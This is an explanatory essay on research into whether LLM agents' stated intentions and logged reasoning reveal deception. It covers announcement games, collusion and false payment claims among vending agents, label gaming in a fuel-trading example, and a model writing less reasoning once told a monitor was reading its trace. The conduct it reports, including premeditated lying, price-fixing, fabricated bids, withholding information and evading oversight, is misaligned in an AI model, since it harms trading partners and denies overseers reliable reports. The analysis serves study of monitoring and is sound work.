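In *When Agents Lie* (July 2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues let agents write their own announcements and play the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, each of the five agents first wrote a private plan stating what it intended to do, what it would announce and how it would react to the others. The agents then made their announcements in turn, and each chose its action after seeing all of them. After every round, the agents learned what everyone had done and scored one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5, and those scores went into their next plans.

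The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. At first, all five agents in a group ran the same model. With 20 repetitions, this gave 1,000 agent-rounds (one agent playing one round) for each model and game.

The three steps make it possible to ask whether an agent had planned its deviation before it made the announcement. If P is the planned action, A the announced action and F the final action, then

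premeditation rate = (agent-rounds with F ≠ A and P ≠ A) / (agent-rounds with F ≠ A).

In a game with two actions, an agent that meets both conditions in the numerator must have carried out its plan. With six actions, an agent could meet both without doing so, for example by planning to contribute 0 tokens, announcing 5 and contributing 2. The researchers write that they don't count such cases as premeditated, but the printed formula would include them. The figures for the two-action games are therefore less ambiguous.

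How often a model broke its announcements depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 broke them in 15.3% of agent-rounds in Weakest Link and 96.7% in the Diner's Dilemma. Llama's rate ranged from about 10% in the Tragedy of the Commons to 98.6% in El Farol. Claude kept every announcement in Weakest Link but broke 61.9% of its announcements in the Volunteer's Dilemma. Weakest Link gives agents little reason to break an announcement. If everyone announces an effort of 5 and keeps to it, each agent gets a payoff of 5, and an agent that drops to 4 gets only 4.

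The three highest deviation rates were for GPT-5.2 and Llama in the Diner's Dilemma and Llama in El Farol, and in each case more than 99% of the deviations were premeditated. Across all 18 combinations of model and game, the share was about 79%. GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma was the clearest exception. It deviated in 29.2% of agent-rounds but had planned to in only 1.3%, so 4.5% of its deviations were premeditated. In El Farol, about a third of GPT-5.2's deviations were premeditated, although the paper's introduction puts the figure above 96%.

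Shi and colleagues call the unplanned deviations impulsive, but some may have followed a plan that the measure missed. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, a sensible plan is to volunteer unless someone else does. An agent with that plan might record and announce "volunteer" as its intended action, then decline after hearing another agent volunteer. The measure would count this as unplanned because it uses only the intended action and ignores what the agent wrote about its reactions.

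You can't tell from the deviation rate alone whether an agent is cheating anyone. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 agents announced CHEAP, ordered EXPENSIVE and earned $2.00 a round. Llama agents broke their announcements slightly more often, in 98.4% of agent-rounds, but they announced EXPENSIVE and ordered CHEAP. They earned $2.99 a round, almost the best that a group can do together, yet they gave one another an average trust score of only 1.07 out of 5. The study does not establish why Llama announced a worse action than it took. In the fuel trade, an agent like this would mark every order SPECULATE and then buy exactly what its firm needed. The only harm would be that the firm paid the speculator's price.

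### What changed over ten rounds

Some models became more truthful with experience. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude broke every announcement in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. Its agents had mostly stopped announcing CHEAP but still ordered EXPENSIVE, so its payoff barely moved from $2.00.

Public Goods followed a similar course. GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements at first but only 1% in the ninth round, by which time its payoff had fallen to 5.00, the amount a player gets when nobody contributes. Claude's deviations fell from 100% to 8%, but its payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07, so its agents had begun to contribute as well as to tell the truth. A lender reading an agent's record should judge honesty and cooperation separately, because an agent whose announcements were all accurate may have announced a long series of bets and then made them.

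In other cases, agents kept no more of their announcements as they gained experience, or kept fewer. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 agents broke between 90% and 100% of their announcements in every round, even though they gave one another an average trust score of 1.17 and had clearly stopped believing one another's announcements. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, the share of announcements that GPT-5.2 agents broke rose from 10% in the first round to 38% in the sixth. Shi and colleagues suggest that the agents learned to leave volunteering to others.

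### When two models read an announcement differently

Trading partners will often run different models, so the researchers also tested mixed groups. In the Diner's Dilemma, a single Llama agent that spoke first averaged $0.82 a round among four GPT-5.2 agents, which averaged $2.37. Among four Claude agents, it averaged $0.02 and they averaged $2.62. When it spoke last, after hearing everyone else, it averaged only $0.23 with the GPT-5.2 agents and −$0.10 with the Claude agents.

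Shi and colleagues attribute this to how the models interpret announcements. In their account, Llama treats an announcement as a commitment and orders CHEAP when the others announce CHEAP, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat it as cheap talk and order EXPENSIVE anyway. If they are right, a dealer's agent could take "we will hold these futures until we buy the fuel" as binding when the firm's agent had not meant it as a commitment.

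A diner who orders CHEAP while four others order EXPENSIVE loses $1.80, and the others gain $3.20 each. If the majority ordered EXPENSIVE every time, the averages imply that the Llama agent that spoke first ordered CHEAP in about 31% of rounds among GPT-5.2 agents and 52% among Claude agents.

Why it did so is less clear. When Llama spoke first among Claude agents, its actions matched Claude's announcements 55% of the time, while Claude's actions matched Llama's announcements 80% of the time. This is the reverse of what the explanation predicts, though such matches can be coincidental. Llama also did not always lose, since two Llama agents playing with three GPT-5.2 agents earned $2.85 a round more than the GPT-5.2 agents did.

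A gap in payoffs does not always mean exploitation, either. In El Farol, a Claude agent that spoke after four Llama agents earned 8.55 a round while they earned almost nothing. It went to a bar they had left nearly empty, which did not reduce their payoffs.

When Claude and GPT-5.2 played the Diner's Dilemma with each other, both ordered EXPENSIVE and earned $2.00. Both usually announced CHEAP in the first round, but in at least some seating orders they were truthfully announcing EXPENSIVE by the fourth round. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4.0, while their payoffs stayed the same.

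### Did the prompts produce the plans?

According to the April study, models mostly break their announcements without remarking on it, while according to the July study they mostly plan the break in advance. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers asked. In April the models were given ready-made announcements, so they had no chance to plan a deception, and they scored low unless they mentioned the broken announcement unprompted. In July the researchers asked each agent separately what it would do and what it would announce. An agent that gave two different answers and then acted on the first had by definition premeditated its deviation, even if it never used a word like "lie".

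Asking the two questions separately also suggests to agents that the answers may differ. The July prompts told agents to maximise their outcome, and before the last step they repeated the agent's plan and announcement and asked for its "ACTUAL action". Some of the agreement between plan and action may therefore be copying, which Wang's poker agents did almost without error. But the agents in July could have copied the announcement instead, since it was in the same prompt. The prompts may have made planned deception more common, but they cannot explain why premeditation rates ran from 4.5% to 100% across models that received the same instructions in every game.

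Shi, Zhang and colleagues examined the question more directly in another 2026 study, *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*. They put agents running GPT-5.4 into a simulation in which the agents gathered resources and sent one another free-form messages. The prompts did not mention deception or strategy, and the simulation had no announcement step. Agents whose goals were fully aligned still deceived one another in 28.65% of their messages, compared with 21.65% for competing agents. The difference was much larger when the researchers counted deception per opportunity instead of per message, because competing agents often stopped talking and hoarded resources.

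Premeditation depended on the agents' goals. Aligned agents planned about a fifth of their deception (4.23 impulsive rounds for each premeditated one), while competing agents planned about four-fifths (4.01 premeditated rounds for each impulsive one). Agents can therefore plan deception without a prompt that asks for a plan and an announcement separately, at least when they have something to gain. The high rate of deception among aligned agents is harder to interpret, because they had no obvious reason to mislead their partners and mostly hadn't planned to. Some of these messages may have been mistakes.

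The announcement games do seem to determine the form that deception takes, because they require every agent to say something. In the simulation, agents could stay silent, and between 61% and 93% of premeditated rounds contained no deceptive message at all because the agents carried out their plans by withholding information. A check that looks for false statements would miss this. It would also miss a firm that buys 100 contracts from one dealer as a HEDGE and another 150 elsewhere without announcing them.

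*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) offers broader evidence that an agent's public messages can differ from its private reasoning. In the study, 11 models and 50 people played 24 games that mix cooperation and conflict, and the researchers scored their actions, reasoning and messages separately. Models built for long reasoning did well on reasoning and poorly on communication. In the hardest games, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 94 for its reasoning and 58 for its messages. The researchers also warn that an agent can behave cooperatively while reasoning opportunistically, which a counterpart that sees only the behaviour would miss.

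They report that people were more consistent than models across the three scores. The averages for the hardest games do not show this for the best models, since Claude Opus 4.5's three scores lie within about 2 points of one another and the human scores within about 7. Claude Opus 4.5 also judged the reasoning. More importantly, these scores measure quality, and a model that reasons well but writes poor messages has not necessarily said one thing and planned another. The July games are better evidence on that question.

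### The plan as a predictor

Shi and colleagues published a table from which we can calculate how often an agent's final action matched its announcement and how often it matched its private plan. The table covers the two-action games played by groups in which every agent ran the same model.

| Game | Model | Action matched announcement | Action matched private plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | GPT-5.2 | 3.3% | 99.9% |
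| Diner's Dilemma | Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.3% | 99.5% |
| Diner's Dilemma | Llama 4 Maverick | 1.6% | 99.4% |
| El Farol Bar | GPT-5.2 | 50.7% | 61.5% |
| El Farol Bar | Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.4% | 68.4% |
| El Farol Bar | Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4% | 100.0% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | GPT-5.2 | 70.8% | 53.7% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.1% | 64.4% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Llama 4 Maverick | 34.3% | 90.5% |

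On average, the action matched the announcement 37% of the time and the plan 82% of the time. The plan predicted the action better in eight of the nine cases. Its advantage was greatest in the Diner's Dilemma, where a selfish player's best choice doesn't depend on what the others do. In the other two games, the best choice does depend on the others, and agents revised their plans after hearing the announcements. The exception was GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where its plans matched its actions only slightly more than half the time and its announcements were more accurate.

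The researchers caution that a private plan is also text written by the model and may not reflect what caused the action. In most of these games, the plans still predicted the agents' actions far better than the announcements did. But the agents had been told that no other player would see their plans, and an agent that expected the lender to read its plan might write a different one.

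## What logged reasoning reveals about intent in simulated commerce

In the July announcement games, every agent had to write down a private plan, which the researchers could compare with its announcement. A company that reviews its agents' logs has only what the agents happened to write before each message. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examines how much such logs reveal. It compares 2,583 emails between competing AI agents with records of the agents' actions and with the reasoning logged just before each email.

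The emails come from Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation that the company Andon Labs maintains. Typically, four agents each run a vending machine at the same location and compete for the same customers for a simulated year. Each agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and goes out of business if it misses the fee ten days in a row. It sets its own prices, buys stock from outside suppliers, and can send money, goods or private emails to its rivals. Its instructions are to run the business profitably, with no mention of deception or collusion. Li and colleagues studied 20 of these simulated years, with 13 models. These included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer versions have since replaced.

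### From the email to the reasoning

Li and colleagues began by having an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, classify each email with the identities of the sending and receiving models hidden. An email counted as misaligned if it contained a threat, collusion, manipulation or a false factual claim. Agents were colluding if they coordinated what they sold, for example by agreeing to charge $3 for a Coke, but not if they coordinated what they bought, for example by pooling an order to get a wholesale discount. Manipulation meant unfair pressure or misleading framing without a provable falsehood. In one example from the judge's instructions, an agent tells a rival whose machine is empty that the only way to restock in time is to buy the agent's Cokes at three times their cost.

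In the next stage, the judge picked out checkable claims about the sender's identity, prices, stock and past actions, and an ordinary program compared them with the simulator's logs. An email containing a materially false claim counted as a false factual claim, however innocent it looked. Li and colleagues left out claims about cash balances because balances change during the day and many honest statements would have looked false.

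Finally, the judge looked for signs of intent in the sender's reasoning. It did not see the email at this stage, so the wording could not influence its verdict. The possible verdicts included deliberate deception, manipulation and collusion, but also ordinary competition and honest confusion. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote to a rival under the name Charlie Downs and proposed charging $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Its reasoning just before the email mentioned contacting the rival about price coordination.

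### What the reasoning confirmed

By this method, 325 emails, or 12.6%, were misaligned. They appeared in all 20 simulated years, and 59 of the 79 agents sent at least one. About 65% of them contained false factual claims and about 21% involved collusion. Without the false claims, the misaligned share would be 4.4%, so the overall rate depends heavily on whether a false statement counts as misconduct without proof that the sender meant to deceive.

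An agent was more likely to send a misaligned email if its rival had recently sent it one. The odds were 1.65 times as high, which would raise a 10% chance to about 15.5%. The effect was weaker but persisted when Li and colleagues compared each agent with its own usual behaviour. An agent's record with one trading partner may therefore be a poor guide to how it will treat another. More capable models were neither more nor less likely to send misaligned emails.

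Reasoning was available for 218 of the 325 misaligned emails, and the judge used it to confirm intent in 33 of those (15.1%). Most of the 33 involved collusion, and the rest involved manipulation or threats. The judge did not confirm intent for any of the 131 false factual claims with available reasoning.

The reasoning was thus most informative about price-fixing, where a reader needed it least. An agent that wants to fix prices has to propose this to its rivals, so its email already reveals the plan. In Andon Labs' June 2026 post *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, the newer model Claude Fable 5 describes its own plan as "technically collusion" and writes that the payoff could be significant. A reader would most want the reasoning to help when an agent lies about a payment, because the agent has no reason to reveal the lie to the recipient.

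The judge also found what Li and colleagues call knowing misrepresentation in the reasoning behind 69 emails that had passed the first two stages. A recipient would have had no reason to suspect these emails. Li and colleagues don't state how many of the 2,258 unflagged emails had reasoning to read, so we can't calculate a rate. The judge's instructions also classed a plan to hide information as deceptive and gave "they don't need to know" as an example of the evidence. It is normal for a business to keep a cheap supplier's name from a competitor, but recommending an expensive supplier while pretending to help is misleading. The judge didn't see the emails at this stage, so it couldn't check which of these the agent had done.

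Li and colleagues repeated all three stages with judges from two other companies.

| Judge | Emails flagged as misaligned | False claims with confirmed intent | Unflagged emails with dishonest reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 325 (12.6%) | 0 of 131 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 298 (11.5%) | 4 of 127 | 91 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 268 (10.4%) | 5 of 105 | 131 |

The other two judges gave more than 93% of emails the same label as Sonnet, but this figure is high partly because most of the emails were routine. Among the flagged emails, any two judges agreed roughly 73% of the time. Most of the disagreements arose because one judge had not picked out a claim for the program to check, and only 2 of 472 came from the program's verdicts.

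The judges differed much more about intent. GPT-5.6 Terra found 131 unflagged emails with dishonest reasoning, nearly twice as many as Sonnet, although both read the same reasoning. But Terra had flagged fewer emails, so some of those 131 may be emails that Sonnet had flagged.

Judges can also agree on a wrong verdict. All three gave identical verdicts on 50 emails that one of the researchers had labelled by hand. The accuracy figures for the classification stage imply that they all caught the same four of the seven misaligned emails and wrongly flagged the same one of the other 43.

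Li and colleagues describe their counts of intent as lower bounds because the judges read reasoning summaries, not full traces, and could not have found a plan to deceive a rival if the summary left it out. Such omissions are likely because summaries cut so much. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that the full reasoning of Claude models on programming problems was about five times as long as the summary. In another example, the summary left out all the mathematics and covered only the closing remarks about how to format the answer. The missing text makes the counts too low, but the broad definition of deception could make the count of 69 too high, so it is a less secure minimum than the count of 33.

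### When a false statement is a lie

Suppose the fuel agent tells its lender that it has paid a supplier, but the bank record shows no payment to that supplier. The record alone cannot establish that the agent lied, because it does not show whether the agent knew the statement was false.

False claims about payments (137) and transfers of goods (70) made up 84.5% of all false claims in the vending emails. The agents had a banking tool that listed their recent transactions, and according to Li and colleagues, they could have used it to verify or refute all 137 payment claims. In 73% of these cases, the agent had read the ledger within the previous simulated day. The agents had no equivalent tool for transfers of goods. They could look up only their current stock, so they had to rely on their notes and what they retained of their past actions.

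*Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of methods for detecting deception, defines a "knowing falsehood" as a statement that the model believes to be false. Clear evidence in the text the model is working from, such as a tool's output, is enough to establish the belief. By this standard, some of the false payment claims that agents made after looking at the ledger could be knowing falsehoods, even if the agents' reasoning never mentioned them. However, a ledger doesn't state that a payment is missing, so the agent has to notice its absence. An agent that read the ledger the day before may also believe that it has paid since.

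The agents were also careless in general. Of the 755 emails with at least one claim that the agent could have checked with a tool, only 20.5% came immediately after a check of any such claim. Claims made right after a relevant check were false 44.1% of the time, compared with 29.1% for the rest. This difference could be due to chance once Li and colleagues controlled for the type of claim and the model. Agents may check mostly when their affairs are already in disorder.

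Another result weakly suggests that many of the false claims were mistakes. When agents were short of stock and depended more on their rivals, the odds of manipulation were about 8.6 times as high (a very imprecise estimate), but the odds of a false claim barely changed. If agents had been lying to obtain goods, we would expect more false claims when they were short. They could still have lied about payments for other reasons, such as to put off a creditor.

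Li and colleagues conclude that intent is "neither established nor excluded". But Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School, who studied the same simulation with Harper Jung, calls the agents' misconduct deliberate and "not an accident" in the Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026). He says their logs can resemble the guilty mind in criminal law. The examples are unpaid refunds and price-fixing, where the agents discussed their choices in the logs. Both views can be right, because an agent can plan a cartel and lose track of its payments in the same year. But the cartel logs are not evidence that the false payment claims were lies.

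In a later run of the simulation, Claude Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids while earning a record average balance of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). These false statements are harder to blame on poor record-keeping, because an agent is less likely to misremember an offer it never received than to forget whether it paid a bill.

A better test is to establish what the agent knows before it has a reason to lie. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) does this for customer service. The researchers give a model the company's policy and a customer's record and ask whether the customer is entitled to, say, a refund. If the model answers correctly, it then deals with the customer under private pressure to keep costs down, with instructions that do not mention lying. A false denial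 is then much harder to explain as ignorance, and a comparison run without the pressure shows how often the model makes false claims anyway. Of the 18 models tested, some rarely made false claims under pressure, while others did so in several of the eight areas of business, which included refunds, insurance claims and debt collection. The method can't prove that the model had the right answer in mind when it wrote to the customer, but it provides much stronger evidence that it did than a log that merely contains a false statement.

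### Promises in misaligned emails

Li and colleagues also checked 525 of the agents' promises to send each other money or goods against later transfers. Agents kept 56.9% of the 58 promises in misaligned emails, but only 31.5% of the 467 in neutral ones. All four models with enough promises of both kinds showed this pattern, and the gap was widest for Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 83% and 29%. If there were no real difference, all four would lean this way by chance one time in 16.

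According to Li and colleagues, this rules out the idea that the misaligned emails came from agents that were unable to follow through on what they wrote. It does show that the agents could carry out a transfer they had promised, but it provides little evidence about the false payment claims, which concern the past and depend on accurate records. The two groups of promises may also differ in kind. The count includes offers, which can lapse because the other agent turns them down, and goods offered as part of a price-fixing deal may be more welcome than goods offered in a routine email.

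An honest-looking message can still be unreliable for a lender. Agents failed to keep more than two-thirds of the promises they made in neutral emails. A lender that screened out every misaligned email would have been left with these promises, which agents were less likely to keep than those in the misaligned emails.

### When the reasoning is silent

The absence of a dishonest plan in the reasoning also does not show that an agent is honest. The summary may leave out details, and an agent can omit an influence even from its full trace, as models often did with the planted hints.

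An agent may also have made its decision long before the action being examined. The vending agents paid for the text they generated, and Soltes reports that some went from weighing refund requests carefully to dismissing most of them, often without review. Someone who read only the later logs would see refunds refused without a stated reason, because the agent had stopped thinking about the requests.

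Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, gave ten agents tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. The agents were told to cooperate and maximise the group's revenue. They lost nothing by sending a piece and kept a copy, so they had nothing to gain from withholding it. Over 20 rounds, ten agents running OpenAI's o3 completed 34 tasks, while a simple program that always asked, shared and submitted completed about 204.

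To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system answered every request, o3 reached 94.9% of the program's output, so it could do the rest of the job. But it reached only 15.2% when the system made all the requests and o3 had to answer them.

The researchers also searched the "private thoughts" that agents wrote each round for signs of what they call hard defection. They found such signs in 39.3% of o3's thoughts and in none of the thoughts from Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which shared readily.

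| Model | Output when requests were automatic, as a share of the program's | Thoughts with signs of hard defection |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 15.2% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| o3-mini | 17.2% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.4% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.1% | 0.0% |

The 39.3% is the share of o3's thoughts that matched a phrase search, and most of the matches were bargaining terms such as "leverage". The search would also have counted an agent that planned to "leverage the directory" to find a piece, so the figure does not mean that o3 decided to withhold information in two-fifths of its thoughts. Some of its thoughts were explicit, however, including one in which it planned to wait for replies before sending anything.

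The agent also had to write these thoughts in each response to explain its complete strategy, so they were not hidden reasoning. That makes them closer to the private plans in the announcement games than to the summaries in the vending study, and the percentages from the two studies are not comparable.

Even with that prompt, the reasoning of o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed almost no sign of holding back, yet their results were very different. Someone reading it could not have predicted which model would hurt the group's results. The lack of such signs in o3-mini's reasoning is consistent with either unwillingness to share or incompetence. In the test with automatic requests, it answered about three-quarters of them but also failed to submit 39% of the tasks it was ready to complete.

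When Yadav and colleagues paid agents a bonus for each piece of information they shared, worth 10% of a task, o3's output rose from 34 tasks to 100, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed. This strengthens the evidence that o3 had been holding back. But telling o3 to send information to any agent that asked, along with similar advice on requesting and submitting, raised its output to 63 tasks without any bonus. Part of what looked like deliberate refusal may therefore have been a failure to understand what cooperation required.

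## How a declared intention can be gamed

In the poker, announcement and vending studies, no other player read an agent's private reasoning, so no agent could get a better price by writing one reason instead of another. If a dealer starts offering better prices for certain stated reasons, agents that write SPECULATE on their bets lose money by doing so. They then have a reason to write something else, so the label's past accuracy becomes a poor guide to its future accuracy.

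### What a discount does to the label

Suppose that 60% of fuel futures orders come from hedgers and 40% from speculators. Hedgers write HEDGE on 95% of their orders and mislabel the rest by mistake. At first the dealer charges everyone the same price, and speculators write HEDGE only 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an order marked HEDGE comes from a hedger is

(0.60 × 0.95) / (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.10) = 0.57 / 0.61 ≈ 93%.

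The label has raised the dealer's belief from 60% to 93%, which seems to justify the $5,000 discount for hedgers. But speculators want the discount too, and soon they write HEDGE 90% of the time. The calculation becomes

0.57 / (0.57 + 0.40 × 0.90) = 0.57 / 0.93 ≈ 61%.

The label now moves the dealer's belief by about one percentage point, because hedgers write HEDGE 1.06 times as often as speculators, down from 9.5 times. Hedgers are as truthful as before, so a dealer who tested the label only on known hedgers would notice nothing wrong.

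Say the dealer earns $10,000 on a hedger's order at the discounted price and loses $30,000 on a speculator's.

| Speculators' orders marked HEDGE | Chance that an order marked HEDGE is a hedger's | Dealer's average result on such an order |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | +$7,400 |
| 47.5% | 75% | 0 |
| 90% | 61% | −$5,500 |
| 100% | 59% | −$6,500 |

The discount is no longer worth offering once speculators mislabel 47.5% of their orders. Nothing stops them from mislabeling more, because each speculator saves $5,000 by writing HEDGE whatever the others do. If all speculators write it, an order marked HEDGE is slightly less likely to be a hedge than the average order, because only hedgers ever forget the label.

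### How much can a message convey when interests differ?

A lender may share more interests with the firm than the dealer does. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much cheap talk can convey when two sides' interests partly align. A sender who knows something the receiver does not chooses a message, and the receiver then chooses an action that affects them both.

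In the standard textbook example, the sender knows a number m, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the receiver picks a number a. The receiver's loss is (a − m)² and the sender's is (a − m − b)², so the receiver wants a to equal m, while the sender wants it to equal m + b. The number b measures how far their interests diverge.

Let m be the share of the firm's futures that covers its fuel need. The lender makes the firm keep cash against losses on its futures, but exempts a fraction a of the futures from this rule. The lender wants a to equal m. The firm wants a to be somewhat higher than m, say by 10 percentage points, because idle cash is expensive. It does not want all its futures exempted, since it could then run out of money after a fall in the fuel price.

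The lender can't rely on exact percentages, because a firm with a hedged share of 40% would report 50% if it expected to be believed. Broad categories can be credible, because a firm can exaggerate only by reporting the next category up, which may get it a larger exemption than it wants. With b = 0.1, the firm can credibly report whether its share is below or above 30%. The lender then exempts the midpoint of the reported range, either 15% or 65%. A firm with a share of 25% would like an exemption of 35%. It reports truthfully because 15% is only 20 points too low, while the 65% it would get by lying is 30 points too high. The firm with 250 contracts and a hedged share of 40% truthfully reports "above 30%" and gets 65%.

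The cut-off x is the share at which the firm is indifferent between the two reports. The exemption it wants, x + b, must then lie halfway between x/2 and (x + 1)/2, which gives

x = 1/2 − 2b.

At b = 0.05, the firm could credibly report one of three categories, with cut-offs at about 13% and 47%. At b = 0.25, the two-category cut-off reaches zero, and at that value or above no message conveys anything. Crawford and Sobel proved that, under fairly general assumptions, equilibrium messages divide the possibilities into ranges in this way, and that in the most informative equilibrium the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected errors in part of the proof, and the theorem still holds. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the sender can reveal everything if the two sides'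 interests are identical, and the message conveys nothing if their interests are exactly opposed.

Honest labels are harder to sustain under the dealer's discount than under the lender's reserve. Every firm wants the lower price, whatever it holds, so in equilibrium the labels can't affect the price.

The model assumes that a sender loses nothing by lying, but some language models behave as if they do. In the announcement games, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-30B usually kept to an announcement when they could have gained by breaking it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a range and verifiable disclosure, in which agents can withhold information but cannot lie, at the other. A HEDGE label from a model that is reluctant to lie falls somewhere between the two, and it stays informative until the firm switches to a model that lies more readily.

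### Forms of gaming in the fuel trade

The crudest way to game a declared intention is to give a trade a false label. A firm with no fuel to buy orders 100 contracts and marks them HEDGE. Asking for fuel invoices or a supply contract would expose the false label, because the firm could not produce either for the quantity it claims to need.

An agent can also give a true label to a position with mixed purposes. If the firm that needs 100,000 barrels buys 250 contracts, its agent can defend the word HEDGE by pointing to the first 100. Comparing the whole position with the fuel need exposes the excess. Mixed motives are harder to detect when the quantities match. The firm could buy exactly 100 contracts, but only in quarters when it expects fuel prices to rise, and leave its need uncovered in the others. Each order would look like a hedge, but over several years the firm's purchases would follow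 its price forecasts rather than its fuel needs.

An agent can also avoid making a false statement by keeping its claim vague or narrow. "For risk-management purposes" is too vague for any later event to contradict. "These 100 contracts cover our April fuel" may be true even if the agent buys another 150 from a second dealer. To expose either tactic, the dealer has to ask for a quantity, a date and the firm's total position with all dealers. With typed claims, the agent must commit to answers on such points. In Bańka and Chudziak's experiment, the Trader could add a short explanation, but an unaudited proposal generally needed acceptable typed claims to be approved.

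Vague wording can hide a purpose even in a full trace. OpenAI compared how GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol described their workarounds on impossible coding tasks. Sol tended to write explicitly that it was bypassing the constraint, while Astra often called the same thing normal code modularization. A trading agent could describe the sale of its hedge as "rebalancing", and a dealer would need the list of trades to learn what that meant.

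The purpose can also change after approval. The firm buys 100 contracts, receives the discount and sells them after a $5 rise. Trading records show the sale but not when the agent decided on it. The sale may be proper. If the firm has lost a big delivery contract, it no longer needs the fuel and would be speculating if it kept the futures. The dealer has to check whether the fuel need fell before the sale. If it didn't, and the firm has sold after every price rise for two years, a change of plan is hard to believe. A plan the agent wrote before the trade would be even better evidence, provided the agent didn't expect the dealer to read it.

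Finally, an agent can act for one reason and declare another. For example, it might place an order because of a price forecast, then cite the spring fuel bill when explaining the order to the dealer. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading agents, warns that a model summarising its trades may invent a strategic reason for a random failure. It recommends that each explanation include the order number and a digital fingerprint of the market data at the time, so that an auditor can replay the data and check claims such as high trading costs.

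Such a check exposes invented facts, but it doesn't expose an agent that cites a true fact that had no influence on the order. The spring fuel bill exists whether or not the agent considered it. Running the agent again with the fuel need set to zero would show whether the bill affected the order.

The auditor may also be a language model, and the agent can tailor its wording to that model. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) describes a test of models as financial auditors. Eight of the tasks tested whether the models would accept overstated claims, for instance about profitability. Leading models could often find mechanical evidence, such as a risk control's changes to an order, but adversarial wording could still mislead them. So a dealer would do better to ask its auditing agent whether 250 exceeds the firm's documented need than to ask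 whether the order is a genuine hedge.

A penalty for failing an audit would discourage false labels, because an auditor can compare the label with invoices. It would do much less to discourage a planned early sale.

### Gaming without a plan to deceive

A label can become worthless even if no agent sets out to deceive. Suppose a firm tries out 100 trading agents. Half of them habitually write HEDGE on 10% of their bets, and the other half on 90%. The firm keeps each agent with a probability equal to the share of its bets that won the discount. This leaves about 5 agents from the first group and 45 from the second, and raises the average rate of false labels from 50% to 82%. No agent has changed its behaviour, and the firm may never have looked at the labels.

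Training can have the same effect inside a single model. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) notes that research has found some training choices make traces less informative and encourage models to obscure their reasoning. However, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) reports that training can also make them more informative.

Whether an agent writes a false label deliberately or out of habit matters for the remedy, though hardly for the price of a single trade, since the dealer loses the same $30,000 either way. The dealer can test which it is by telling some firms in advance that the label won't affect the price. An agent that lies to get the discount then has no reason to lie, while one whose habit comes from training or selection will probably still write HEDGE. A deliberate liar may also stop once it learns of a penalty, whereas a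 habit persists until the firm retrains or replaces the agent. But a habit is stable, so a dealer who has measured it can correct for it.

It is often impossible to tell from the text whether a model is deliberately concealing its reasons. OpenAI cautions that Astra's mild euphemisms are not necessarily evidence of deliberate concealment. In a related test on health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its traces gave reasons that looked independent of that opinion. However, Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than Sol's did. A model trying to hide the influence would be unlikely to mention it in the answer the patient reads.

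### When the agent knows it has a reader

Another of OpenAI's tests suggests that a model changes what it writes in its trace when it knows the trace is being read. The researchers instructed Astra to break into a decoy storage system, which it seldom did unprompted. A monitor that read only the traces caught every successful attack. The researchers then added a message telling Astra that the monitor was reading its trace, without asking it to hide anything. The monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Astra wrote much less, and in some successful attacks at the highest reasoning settings it wrote no reasoning at all.

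When the researchers asked Astra to answer questions wrongly on purpose, however, a similar warning made no clear difference to how often the monitor caught it. Earlier models also reacted less to warnings. In March, a warning had only slightly increased their ability to follow rules about their traces.

Astra shortens its reasoning disproportionately when it is doing something bad. The essay *Astra is hard to monitor* treats this as strong evidence of consciousness of guilt, which is a stronger claim than the test supports. Astra may have learned to write less about forbidden acts when the prompt mentions a monitor, without judging its own conduct. Either way, a dealer that announces it reads traces will get a different trace from the one it would have got otherwise.

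An agent may also assume that someone is reading its reasoning, even if nobody has told it so. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published results on 2 December 2026. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its chain of thought that the evaluators were reading it. In 96% of the runs in one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

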